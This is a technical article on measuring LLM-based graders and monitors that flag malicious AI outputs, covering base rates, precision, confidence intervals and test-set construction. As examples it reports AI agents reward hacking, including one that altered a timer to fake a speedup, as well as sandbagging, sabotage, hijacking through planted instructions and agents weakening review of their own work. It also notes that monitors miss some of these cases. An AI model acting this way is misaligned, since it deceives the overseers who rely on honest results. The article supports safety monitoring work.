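# Evaluating LLM-based graders when malicious outputs are rare: choosing a threshold and testing for signal

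## What a grader's error rates mean when malicious outputs are rare

An LLM-based grader is a large language model, or a system built on one, that reads another model's output and judges whether it is malicious. Graders are also called judges, monitors or guard models. Companies that develop or deploy models use them because a busy system produces too many answers, programs and agent runs for people to read them all. What counts as malicious depends on the grader's instructions. Examples include harmful code slipped into a program, or an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) rigging a test instead of passing it.

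In most deployments, nearly everything the grader reads is harmless, and perhaps one output in a thousand is malicious. A grader that looks excellent on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign outputs can therefore raise seventeen false alarms in daily use for every malicious output it catches.

### From output to flag

The grader typically receives the task and the output. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as graders. Each model read a request and another model's solution, then had to decide whether the solution contained misbehaviour. In one version of the test it gave only a verdict, and in the other it also had to quote its evidence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that labels posts at Pinterest and returns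 a label, a reason and a confidence.

Suppose the grader gives each output a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Someone then has to pick a threshold, and outputs that score at or above it are flagged. A flagged output may go to a human reviewer or be blocked.

Comparing the flags with the truth gives four possible outcomes. "Positive" here means malicious, which takes some getting used to, since the positive cases are the bad ones. A flag on a malicious output is a true positive (TP), and a flag on a benign output is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. A malicious output without a flag is a false negative (FN), or miss. A benign output without a flag is a true negative (TN). Four ratios of these counts do most of the work:

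| Quantity | Formula | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of malicious outputs that the grader flags | True positive rate (TPR), sensitivity, detection rate |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of benign outputs that the grader flags | False alarm rate |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged outputs that are malicious | Positive predictive value (PPV) |
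| Base rate (π) | (TP + FN) / all outputs | Share of all outputs that are malicious | Prevalence |

Recall is calculated only from malicious outputs and FPR only from benign ones, so neither depends on the proportion of outputs that are malicious. Precision does depend on that proportion, because its denominator is all flagged outputs, both malicious and benign.

### An invented grader

The numbers in the running example are invented. The test set holds 10,000 benign outputs and 200 malicious ones, and for simplicity every label is correct. The grader gives none of these outputs a 4 or a 6.

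| Score, or threshold | Benign with this score | Malicious with this score | Benign flagged at this threshold | Malicious flagged at this threshold | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 | 0.0005 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 15 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 120 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 300 | 30 | 400 | 150 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 600 | 20 | 1,000 | 170 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
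| 2 | 2,000 | 20 | 3,000 | 190 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 7,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At threshold 7, the grader flags every output that scores 7, 8, 9 or 10, which is 80 + 15 + 5 + 0 = 100 benign outputs and 40 + 40 + 30 + 10 = 120 malicious ones. Dividing by the class totals gives an FPR of 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 and a recall of 120 / 200 = 0.60. These two rates are the grader's operating point at threshold 7.

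Lowering the threshold raises both recall and FPR. At threshold 1 the grader flags everything, so its perfect recall is no evidence that it can distinguish malicious outputs from benign ones. At threshold 10 it raises no false alarms on 10,000 benign outputs, so its FPR is small but may not be zero.

### The same grader on real traffic

On the test set, threshold 7 produces 220 flags, of which 120 are right. Precision is 120 / 220, or 0.55.

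If the grader runs on a stream of 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are malicious, then π is 0.001. Assuming, optimistically, that recall and FPR carry over unchanged, the grader catches 0.60 × 100 = 60 malicious outputs and also flags 0.01 × 99,900 = 999 benign ones. Of the 1,059 flags, 60 are correct, so precision is 60 / 1,059 = 0.057, or about one in eighteen.

The grader still flags 60% of malicious outputs and 1% of benign ones, as it did on the test set. But the stream has half as many malicious outputs as the test set, so true positives fall from 120 to 60, and about ten times as many benign ones, so false alarms rise from 100 to 999. False alarms now outnumber true positives because the stream has 999 benign outputs for each malicious one, while the test set had 50.

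A balanced test set would have made the grader look even better. With equal numbers of malicious and benign outputs, the same operating point gives a precision of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.01), or 98%. AutoMonitor-Bench is balanced this way, with 1,505 misbehaving solutions and a benign counterpart for each. Yang and colleagues sensibly report the miss rate (one minus recall) and the false alarm rate. Precision on their set would mostly reflect their decision to pair the examples.

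The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given a malicious output into the probability of a malicious output given a flag. A randomly chosen output is malicious and flagged with probability π·TPR. It is benign and flagged with probability (1 − π)·FPR. Those are the only two ways to get a flag, so the share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

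For the stream this is 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.00999) = 0.057, as the counting gave. The same relation is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The left side is the odds that a flagged output is malicious. The first factor on the right is the odds before seeing the grader's verdict, and a flag multiplies those odds by the ratio TPR/FPR, which is 60 at threshold 7. In the test set, that turns odds of 1 to 50 into 60 to 50. In the stream, it turns 1 to 999 into 60 to 999, so although a flag is strong evidence, most flagged outputs there are still benign.

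The formula also gives the FPR at which half of all flags are correct. The two terms in the denominator must then be equal, so at a low base rate the FPR must be about π·TPR. For a TPR of 0.60 in this stream, that is 0.0006, or 6 false alarms per 10,000 benign outputs, compared with 100 for the grader at threshold 7.

Better recall would improve precision only slightly. If the grader caught all 100 malicious outputs at the same FPR, precision would rise from 0.057 to 0.091. Cutting the FPR tenfold at the same recall would raise it to 0.375. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest worked through a case with the same base rate of 0.1% and found that an FPR of only 0.1% makes roughly half of the labeller's detections false. They therefore tune their prompts to minimise FPR while limiting how much recall they give up.

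### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the grader classifies correctly. It is close to useless when malicious outputs are rare. A grader that flags nothing correctly classifies all 99,900 benign outputs in the stream and misclassifies the 100 malicious ones, so its accuracy is 99.9%.

The invented grader at threshold 7 is less accurate. It correctly labels 60 malicious outputs and 98,901 benign ones, for an accuracy of 98.96%. A team that judged it by accuracy alone would switch it off.

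Flagging improves accuracy only if true positives outnumber false positives, meaning that precision is above one half. Going by the test-set rates, only threshold 10 meets this condition in this stream. Anyone who tuned the threshold for accuracy would therefore choose 10 and catch 5 of the 100 malicious outputs.

Accuracy can be misleading even when failures are not extremely rare. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for programmers who use one language model to check another, describes a test set in which 90% of the items deserve a pass. A judge that always answers "pass" is 90% accurate on this set but never catches a toxic slogan. The guide recommends treating failures as the positive class and measuring precision and recall. This is good advice, as long as precision is measured on data with a realistic share of failures.

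### The argument from intrusion detection

Researchers in computer security faced this problem long before language models existed. Intrusion detection systems search a network's logs for break-ins, but almost all the logged activity is ordinary. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how accurate a detector must be when break-ins are this rare.

If a medical test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. This is because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the 99% of sick people who do. Most people guess a much higher chance. The base-rate fallacy is judging such cases by the quality of the test and forgetting how rare the disease is.

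Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations. It writes about 1,000,000 log records a day. He supposes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack and π is 0.00002. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

With those assumptions and perfect recall, an FPR of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of 66%. If recall drops to a more believable 0.7, precision falls only to 58%. But if the FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect recall. At that rate, if the records are grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, the officer would face about 100 false alarms and at most two real ones each day.

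He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. For his installation, he wanted an FPR below 1 in 100,000. In published results, several of the detectors he compared had FPRs 10 to 1,000 times higher than that.

The requirement of 1 in 100,000 depends on his assumed base rate, which he admits is subjective, and on a judgement about how many false alarms a person will tolerate. That judgement is the least well supported part of the argument. No experiments on intrusion detection existed, so he relied on research on control rooms in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Someone with a different base rate or more patient reviewers would need to recalculate the requirement.

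His paper also uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. He defines it as the share of benign events that set off an alarm, which is FPR, but elsewhere he uses "a 50% false alarm rate" to mean that half of the alarms are false, which is one minus precision. In the running example, the first is 1% and the second is 94%, so when a grader is reported to have "a 1% false alarm rate", it is worth checking which one the writer means.

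### Published figures for LLM graders

Recent papers on language-model graders do this calculation more often than before, but at base rates that favor the grader. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that go rogue, includes an LLM judge with a recall of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%. Rogue runs make up 8.1% of the test set, which *StepShield* treats as a realistic base rate, and at that rate the judge's precision is about 60%. If only 0.1% of runs were rogue, the same error rates would give a precision of 1.7%.

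StaticGuard, another detector in the same benchmark, matches fixed patterns instead of using a language model. It has a recall of 86% but an FPR of 78%. Its precision is 8.9%, barely better than the 8.1% expected from picking runs at random.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a similar base rate of 8%, taken from studies of how often users send malicious queries, and describes it as only a stand-in for how often models themselves misbehave. In its worked example, only 44% of flagged queries are malicious at that base rate. A recall of 0.9 with an FPR of 0.1 would produce that figure. Stating the base rate alongside the precision is good practice, because a reader who disagrees with the 8% knows which number to replace.

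Precision falls as positives become rarer. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that check the citations in scientific papers, and assumes that 2% of the entries are bad. At that rate, GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags are false. The odds formula implies that its recall was only about twice its FPR. Some DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad entries but still had a precision below 3%. Even the best tool raised four or five false alarms for each bad entry it caught when 1–2% of entries were bad.

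*HALLMARK* adds that the ranking of the tools stays the same at every base rate, since recall and FPR do not depend on it. The odds formula confirms this for precision, because the tool with the higher ratio of recall to FPR has the higher precision at any base rate. A balanced benchmark can therefore show which of two graders will have the more trustworthy flags, even though it badly overstates how trustworthy they will be. But the ratio should not decide the choice alone. In the running example, it rises from 60 at threshold 7 to 400 at threshold 9, but threshold 9 misses four in five malicious outputs.

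Recall, FPR and base rate all have to count the same unit, or the formula's result is meaningless. In the citation case, one count found 53 papers with bad references among the 4,841 at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. That is about 1.1% of papers, but the share of bad references is lower because each paper has many references. Similarly, a malicious agent run may consist mostly of innocent steps, so the share of malicious steps can be lower than the share of malicious runs.

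### Is a precision of 5.7% bad?

That depends on what happens to flagged outputs. If the system blocks them automatically, the invented grader at threshold 7 stops 60 malicious outputs but also blocks 999 innocent ones, and few users would tolerate that. If a person reviews them instead, the same numbers are much more attractive, because the reviewer finds 60 malicious outputs among the 1,059 flagged, when a random sample of that size would be expected to contain about one.

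Some false alarms are closer calls than others. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts at Pinterest rechecked their labeller's false positives, they typically found material close to the policy line and rarely found plainly harmless posts. A reviewer may learn something from such cases, although they still take time to review and count as errors.

At threshold 7, 98,941 outputs pass without a flag, and 99.96% of them are benign. That percentage may be too reassuring, because 99.9% of the stream was benign before grading and the outputs that pass still include 40 of the 100 malicious ones.

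## Building a test set with enough malicious examples

The test set in the running example holds 200 malicious outputs. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding that many by randomly sampling real traffic would require about 200,000 labels. At two minutes per label, that would take one person more than three years of full-time work. Labelling the entire stream of 100,000 outputs would turn up only about 100.

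Teams enrich their test sets by including a much larger share of malicious outputs than real traffic contains. Every way of doing this favours some kinds of malicious output over others, and the measured recall applies only to the kinds in the set.

### Where the malicious examples come from

One option is to inject failures by editing a malicious step into a real, harmless output. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has built test cases this way. The label is certain because someone inserted the malicious step, and the rest of the output is realistic. But the inserted step may clash with the text around it, and a grader that flags the output because of the clash will seem better at detecting malice than it is.

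Another option is red-teaming, which here means deliberately getting a model to misbehave. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent runs collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. In 1,505 of them, METR had prompted the agent to sabotage its task, refuse it or otherwise hold back. The agents often mentioned in their reasoning that the user had told them to do this, which would have revealed the label to any grader. METR had another model rewrite those passages, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". It edited every reasoning trace the same way, including the benign ones, so that graders couldn't use signs of editing to tell the classes apart. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler misbehaviour. Recall measured on the prompted examples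 is therefore probably too high.

Generated examples can also differ from benign ones in ways unrelated to malice. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines two public test sets of hijacked agents, meaning agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in an email or web page. In one set, the word "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training runs but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. In the other, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in no benign run. A simple classifier based only on word counts flagged 76% of the attacked runs in the first set and none of its 825 benign runs. Running a classifier like this on a new test set is a quick check. If it does well, a grader's high score on the same set is weak evidence that the grader can recognise malicious behaviour.

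Past incidents avoid this problem because they are real, but they include only what someone found. METR's collection has 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking, in which an agent bypasses or ignores a task's constraints to get a better score. METR found them by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and using some automated classification. It could easily have missed a hack with an ordinary score and none of those words. METR found no unprompted examples of most kinds of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), including the most severe.

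The last option is to label the outputs that the grader scores as most suspicious. In the running example, this takes about 18 labels to find each malicious output at threshold 7, compared with 1,000 for random sampling. But it finds only the malicious outputs that the grader already catches. In one of METR's runs, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program altered the clock instead, so that the scoring script measured a thousandth of the real running time. The grader, an older OpenAI model called o4-mini, gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, so labeling only high-scoring outputs would have missed it.

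A team will usually need several of these sources. It should record each example's source and report recall separately for each one, because a single average mostly depends on how many examples the team happened to collect from each source.

### What carries over from an enriched set

Enriching test sets with malicious examples is normal practice. In eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

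Adding more malicious outputs of the same kind reduces the uncertainty in the recall estimate without biasing it, because recall and FPR do not depend on the share of outputs that are malicious. Precision does depend on that share, so a team should calculate it with the formula from the previous section, using the enriched set's recall and FPR and the deployment's base rate.

This calculation assumes that only the proportions of the two classes differ between the test set and deployment. Within each class, the distribution of scores must be the same in both. The formula cannot correct for malicious test outputs that are easier to detect than those in deployment. If the hypothetical grader's recall were 0.30 on real malicious outputs instead of 0.60, it would catch 30 of the 100 in the stream, and its precision would be 2.9%.

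A test set built at the real base rate lets you measure precision directly, but it can force you to discard most of your malicious examples. With 10,000 benign outputs and 200 malicious ones, matching a base rate of 0.1% means keeping only 10 of the malicious ones. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacked runs until attacks reached the target share. For one detector at a 2% attack rate, this gave a confidence interval 2.46 times as wide as the one from keeping every run and reweighting.

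### How many examples are enough

A grader that catches 12 of 20 malicious outputs has a measured recall of 0.60, and so does one that catches 120 of 200. The second result is a much more reliable estimate of recall, and comparing the 95% confidence intervals shows how much more.

The intervals here use the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method, which gives the range of true recall values compatible with the result. For a grader that catches 12 of 20 malicious examples, the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.81. At a true recall of 0.36, the grader would have a 2.5% chance of catching 12 or more, and at 0.81 it would have a 2.5% chance of catching 12 or fewer.

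| Malicious outputs caught | Measured recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.88 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.81 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 120 of 200 | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.67 |

The confidence interval for a grader's miss rate narrows roughly with the square root of the number of malicious examples, so ten times as many examples make it about three times narrower. With twenty, you can't tell whether the grader misses a fifth of attacks or nearly two thirds. A couple of hundred are enough for most decisions.

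The precision of an FPR estimate depends more on the number of false alarms than on the number of benign outputs. At threshold 7, the invented grader raises 100 false alarms on 10,000 benign outputs, which puts its FPR between about 0.008 and 0.012. At threshold 9 it raises only 5, so its FPR could be anywhere from about 0.00016 to 0.0012, a sevenfold range. Even if recall at threshold 9 is exactly 0.20, the grader's precision in the stream could be anywhere from about 15% to 55%.

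If there are no false alarms at all, the measured FPR is zero, but the true FPR may not be. When the true FPR is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent benign outputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends it for samples larger than 30. Supporting a claim that a grader's FPR is below 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 benign outputs with no false alarms. At threshold 10, the invented grader has no false alarms in 10,000 benign outputs, so its FPR could be as high as 0.0003. With its recall of 0.05, its precision in the stream would then be about 14%.

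Abbasi and colleagues handle this well. Their word-counting classifier raised no false alarms, which would give it a precision of 1.000, but they also report an upper bound of 0.004 on its false positive rate and a lower bound of 0.771 on its precision at a 2% attack rate.

#### A study with four positives

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) tested whether language models could spot insider threats, such as employees stealing data, in computer logs. The test set had 385 artificial log entries, four of which showed a threat. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both now old models, each read the set three times.

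Both models caught all four threats every time, for a measured recall of 1.00. The exact 95% confidence interval for four out of four is 0.40 to 1.00, so either model might miss more than half of such threats. The repeat runs do not help much, because they used the same four log entries. It would be a mistake to count them as twelve separate successes, which would raise the lower limit to 0.74.

The sample size came from Cochran's formula, a standard tool for planning surveys. With the usual settings, the formula calls for about 385 people to estimate a percentage of a population to within five points. But recall is a percentage of the threats alone, and there were only four threats.

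The study is more informative about false alarms. Of the 381 ordinary entries, Sonnet 3.7 flagged between 35 and 42 (roughly 10%) and GPT-4o between 165 and 174 (roughly 44%), a difference far too large to be chance. Average precision was 0.094 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.023 for GPT-4o on this set, where threats made up 1% of entries, but at a base rate of 0.1%, Sonnet 3.7's precision would be about 1% even if its recall really were perfect.

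Gelman and colleagues also had to discard an early round of results because the data the models analysed already contained the true labels. This mistake is easy to make, so it is worth checking the test set for labels before any grader sees it.

#### Examples that are not independent

These intervals all assume that the examples are independent. Suppose a team writes 20 attack scenarios and produces ten variants of each. If the grader always catches either all ten variants of a scenario or none, then catching 120 of 200 variants is equivalent to catching 12 of 20 scenarios, and the wider interval for 20 examples applies. In practice, the grader's results on variants of the same scenario are usually only partly correlated, so the appropriate interval is wider than the one for 200 examples but narrower than the one for 20.

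Incidents from real traffic also cluster. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce studied 8,600 coding-agent sessions for problems that included agents weakening the review of their own work. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user. When examples are grouped like this, the confidence interval should come from resampling whole groups. For one of their test sets, Abbasi and colleagues resampled groups of runs that shared a user task.

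### Which benign outputs to include

Benign outputs vary greatly in how likely they are to set off a false alarm. Most are ordinary traffic. A few are hard negatives, which are benign outputs that resemble malicious ones, such as a script an administrator uses to test for weak passwords. Others are failed attacks, in which someone tried to hijack the agent and it did not comply.

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors including a simple statistical model, which flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs, 38.7% of hard negatives and 21.8% of failed attacks. On a different test set, they tested a language-model grader running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which flagged 3.8% of ordinary runs and 6.3% of failed attacks.

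The overall FPR is an average of the rates for each type, weighted by how common each type is:

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k w_k \cdot \text{FPR}_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of benign outputs that belong to type $k$. About 27% of the benign runs in the statistical detector's test were hard negatives, which gave it an overall FPR of 19.2%. If hard negatives made up 1% of benign traffic in deployment, its FPR would be 12.1%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision fell from 0.117 when all benign runs were ordinary to 0.039 when all were hard negatives.

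A single FPR from a mixed test set is therefore hard to use. Reporting the rate for each type lets readers weight the rates by the mix they expect in their own traffic. Each type also needs enough examples. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that, in drug trials, the rule of three applies to subgroups, and the same is true here. For example, no false alarms on 60 hard negatives means only that their FPR is probably below 5%.

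Whoever builds the test set also has to decide what counts as malicious when an attack fails. Abbasi and colleagues look for agents that were successfully hijacked, so they count an agent that ignored the planted instructions as benign. METR counts failed attempts as positive, because it is still worth knowing that an agent tried to sabotage a task. Both choices are reasonable, but the labellers and the grader's instructions must follow the same one.

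### Errors in the labels

The running example assumes that every label is correct. When malicious outputs are rare, even a good labeller can ruin the set of positives.

Labelling the whole stream runs into the same base-rate problem as grading it. If a labeller recognises all 100 malicious outputs but wrongly marks 1% of the benign ones as malicious, 999 benign outputs will be labelled malicious, and 91% of the positive labels will be false.

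The effect of labelling errors on measured recall depends on whether the labeller and the grader make the same mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, the grader at threshold 7 flags the 60 malicious outputs it caught before and about 10 of the 999 mislabelled ones, so measured recall is 70 out of 1,099, or 6%. If the labeller's 999 errors were exactly the grader's 999 false alarms, measured recall would be 96%. True recall is 60% in both cases. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when another language model does the labelling.

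Fixing this takes little work, because a more careful reviewer only has to reread the 1,099 labelled positives, about 1% of the stream. Ideally, this reviewer cannot see the first label or the grader's score. METR reviewed every positive run in its collection by hand for the same reason.

Malicious runs mislabelled as benign raise a grader's measured FPR. METR's collection includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed benign without manual review, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be nearly 500 runs, far more than the 103 natural reward hacks. If the estimate is right, a perfect grader would flag all of the mislabelled runs and appear to have an FPR of about 6%. METR avoids this by reporting its graders' results only on manually reviewed runs.

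Ordinary traffic at a base rate of 0.1% is cleaner. A team could label 10,000 random outputs as benign without reading them, although about 10 would be malicious. At threshold 7, the grader would flag about 6 malicious outputs and 100 benign ones, so the mislabeled outputs would hardly change the measured FPR. At threshold 9, it would flag about 2 malicious outputs and 5 benign ones, which would inflate the measured FPR by 40%. Reading the few outputs that the grader flags removes most of this error.

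### Finding the misses

If reviewers already read the outputs a running grader flags, a team can use their labels to measure precision, but not recall or FPR. In the stream, reviewers would find 60 malicious outputs among 1,059 flags, so precision would be 60/1,059. Measured recall would be 60 out of 60, because unflagged outputs have no labels and any misses go uncounted. Measured FPR would be 100%, because every labelled benign output is one that the grader flagged.

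Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors typically offer a prostate biopsy only to men with a blood test above a certain level, so they learn little about cancers in men below it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. A milder version can affect studies of AI agents. Transluce had a second model challenge every case that its grader flagged as severe, which guards against false alarms but cannot recover severe cases the grader missed. The rate it reported, severe evasion of review in 1.9% of sessions from one public dataset, may therefore be too low.

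Someone has to label unflagged outputs too, but sampling them at random is an inefficient way to find misses. At threshold 7, the stream has 98,941 unflagged outputs, of which 40 are malicious, so a random sample of 1,000 contains 0.4 misses on average. About two times in three, the sample contains none, and estimated recall is 100%. If it contains one, that output represents 99 in the stream, and estimated recall drops to 38%.

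A better method is to divide the unflagged outputs into score bands and sample each band separately. Outputs just below the threshold are much more likely to be malicious than those at the bottom of the scale:

| Score | Outputs in the stream | Malicious among them | Expected malicious in 1,000 labels | Outputs each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,012 | 15 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 3 | 6,004 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
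| 2 | 19,990 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 69,935 | 5 | 0.07 | 70 |

Labelling 1,000 outputs with score 5 turns up about five misses, twelve times as many as a random 1,000. Counting them equally with the rest would make misses look far too common, so each label needs a weight, the number of outputs in the band divided by the number labelled. The estimated number of misses is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\, m_h$$

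where band $h$ has $N_h$ outputs, of which the team labels $n_h$ and finds $m_h$ malicious. On average this gives the correct total of 40, and estimated recall is $60/(60+\hat{M})$.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this kind of sampling on a classifier whose true recall was known. Over 1,000 repeats, drawing 60 examples from each of ten bands gave recall estimates with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

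The gain in the running example is smaller. With 4,000 labels, random sampling estimates the number of misses with a standard error of about 31, and taking 1,000 from each band reduces it to about 25. More than half of the remaining variance comes from score 1, where a single malicious output in the sample would count as 70. Even if the team finds none there, that band could still contain up to 210 by the rule of three. Sampling real traffic can measure the misses near the threshold fairly well, but the team still needs injected examples for outputs that the grader scores as harmless.

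More refined methods give each output its own chance of selection and weight it accordingly. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) found that these methods reached accurate estimates faster than random or simple banded sampling on five of six datasets. They work best when the scores already predict the true labels well. If a grader's scores are unrelated to malice, every band has the same share of malicious outputs, so sampling by score finds no more misses than sampling at random.

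## Getting scores that allow a choice of threshold

A grader that answers only "malicious" or "benign" has a single operating point, set by the wording of its instructions. Suppose the grader in the running example gave no scores and flagged every output that it now scores 7 or higher. It would still produce 1,059 flags from the stream of 100,000 outputs, 60 of them correct. Reviewers with time for only 500 flags would have to pick them at random, and they would find about 28 malicious outputs.

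With scores, the same reviewers could raise the threshold to 8 and read 240 flagged outputs, 40 of them malicious. They would find more malicious outputs with less than half the work.

A team can also make a yes/no grader stricter or more lenient by rewriting its instructions, for example by telling it to flag only clear cases. But the team can't predict how much the new wording will change recall and FPR, so it has to measure both again after every rewrite.

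A ten-point score still limits how many outputs you can choose to flag. In the stream, 819 outputs score exactly 7, so lowering the threshold from 8 to 7 raises the number of flags from 240 to 1,059, and no threshold produces 500. Each score that the grader actually uses provides only one operating point.

### Stated scores bunch on a few values

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the model for one, such as a number from 0 to 100, but models use only a few of the numbers, which limits the choice of threshold. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports a test in which the open model Qwen3-32B labelled 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and stated its confidence as a percentage. The model used eight different percentages, and gave exactly 95% in more than half of its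 answers.

They then discarded the least confident answers and measured the accuracy of the rest. Discarding 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching 98% required the next threshold, which discarded 39.7%. A finer score from the same model, explained below, reached 98% after discarding only 28.1%.

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) found the same bunching more widely. The study compared seven ways of building a score on 25 usable combinations of model and dataset, drawn from nine models and three binary text-classification datasets. Stated confidence produced between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of the test items shared one level.

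Those counts treat a 90%-confident "yes" and a 90%-confident "no" as the same level, because Sun and colleagues wanted to know which answers to trust, whether yes or no. A grader that looks for malicious outputs has to keep the two apart, which could at most double the number of levels. Confidence in a "benign" answer also has to be subtracted from 1 to give a suspicion score, so "benign, 95% confident" becomes 0.05. Skipping this step, which is easy to forget, would put the outputs most confidently labeled benign at the top of the list, next to those most confidently labeled malicious.

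Asking for more digits does not help. When Sun and colleagues asked for confidences to three decimal places, the extra digits were noise, and ranking got worse in all six combinations they tried.

When malicious outputs are rare, only the top few levels of the scale matter. The invented grader already has an FPR of 1% at threshold 7, so all of its higher thresholds divide up the highest-scoring 1% of benign outputs. The 7,000 benign test outputs tied at score 1 make no difference. Neither study tested data this imbalanced. In the data that Sun and colleagues used, 62% to 66% of the items were positive.

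### Ranking, resolution and calibration

A score ranks well if malicious outputs tend to score higher than benign ones. It has good resolution if it offers many thresholds. It is calibrated if you can read it as the probability that an output is malicious, so that, for example, 30% of the outputs with a score of 0.3 are malicious.

A score can have any of these properties without the others:

- A random six-digit number for each output offers a huge choice of thresholds, all useless.
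- A score of 0.001 for every output in the stream is perfectly calibrated, because that is the share of outputs that are malicious. It ranks nothing and leaves nothing to choose.
- A score of 0.6 for every malicious output and 0.5 for every benign one ranks perfectly, but it has only two levels and neither number is a correct probability.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. In the running example, 30 of the 35 test outputs with a score of 9 are malicious, so a team might relabel that score as "86%". In the stream, 15 malicious outputs and about 50 benign ones get the same score, so the correct figure is 23%. The team can get this figure by multiplying the test-set odds of 30 to 5 by the ratio of the two base-rate odds, (1/999)/(1/50), or about 0.05. The result is odds of 0.30, or a probability of 23%.

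Recalibrating a score this way preserves the order of the outputs, so it can't improve the ranking or add thresholds. A team that sets its threshold from measured recall and FPR doesn't need calibrated scores. Calibration matters when people read the scores as probabilities, or when they fix a rule such as "review everything above 0.8" before measuring anything.

Coarse scores make ranking harder to measure. Researchers often plot a score's performance at each threshold, join the points and calculate the area underneath. A coarse score produces only a few points, and joining them with straight lines gives it credit for thresholds it doesn't have. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five scoring methods by plotting accuracy against the share of answers discarded. Agreement among four repeated answers ranked first when they joined the points with straight lines, but last when they used steps.

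The same problem seems to affect the results of Sun and colleagues. They measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which should roughly equal the share of positives when a score has no ability to rank cases. The small model GPT-5-nano gave near-constant confidence on biomedical questions, so its area should have been about 0.62. They list it as 0.811, the area under a straight line from 0.622 to 1. Their conclusion that stated confidence "ranks cases surprisingly well" may therefore be too generous, and their comparisons probably favour coarse scores over fine ones.

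### Five ways to get a score

| Method | Calls per output | Access needed | Levels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1 | Text | Often a dozen or fewer | Large groups of tied outputs |
| Probability of the verdict token | 1 | Token probabilities | Usually hundreds | Little information left after a written rationale |
| Weighted mean over score tokens | 1 | Token probabilities | Usually hundreds | Little information left after a written rationale |
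| Share of "malicious" verdicts in $n$ runs | $n$ | Text | $n + 1$ | Cost, and errors that recur in every run |
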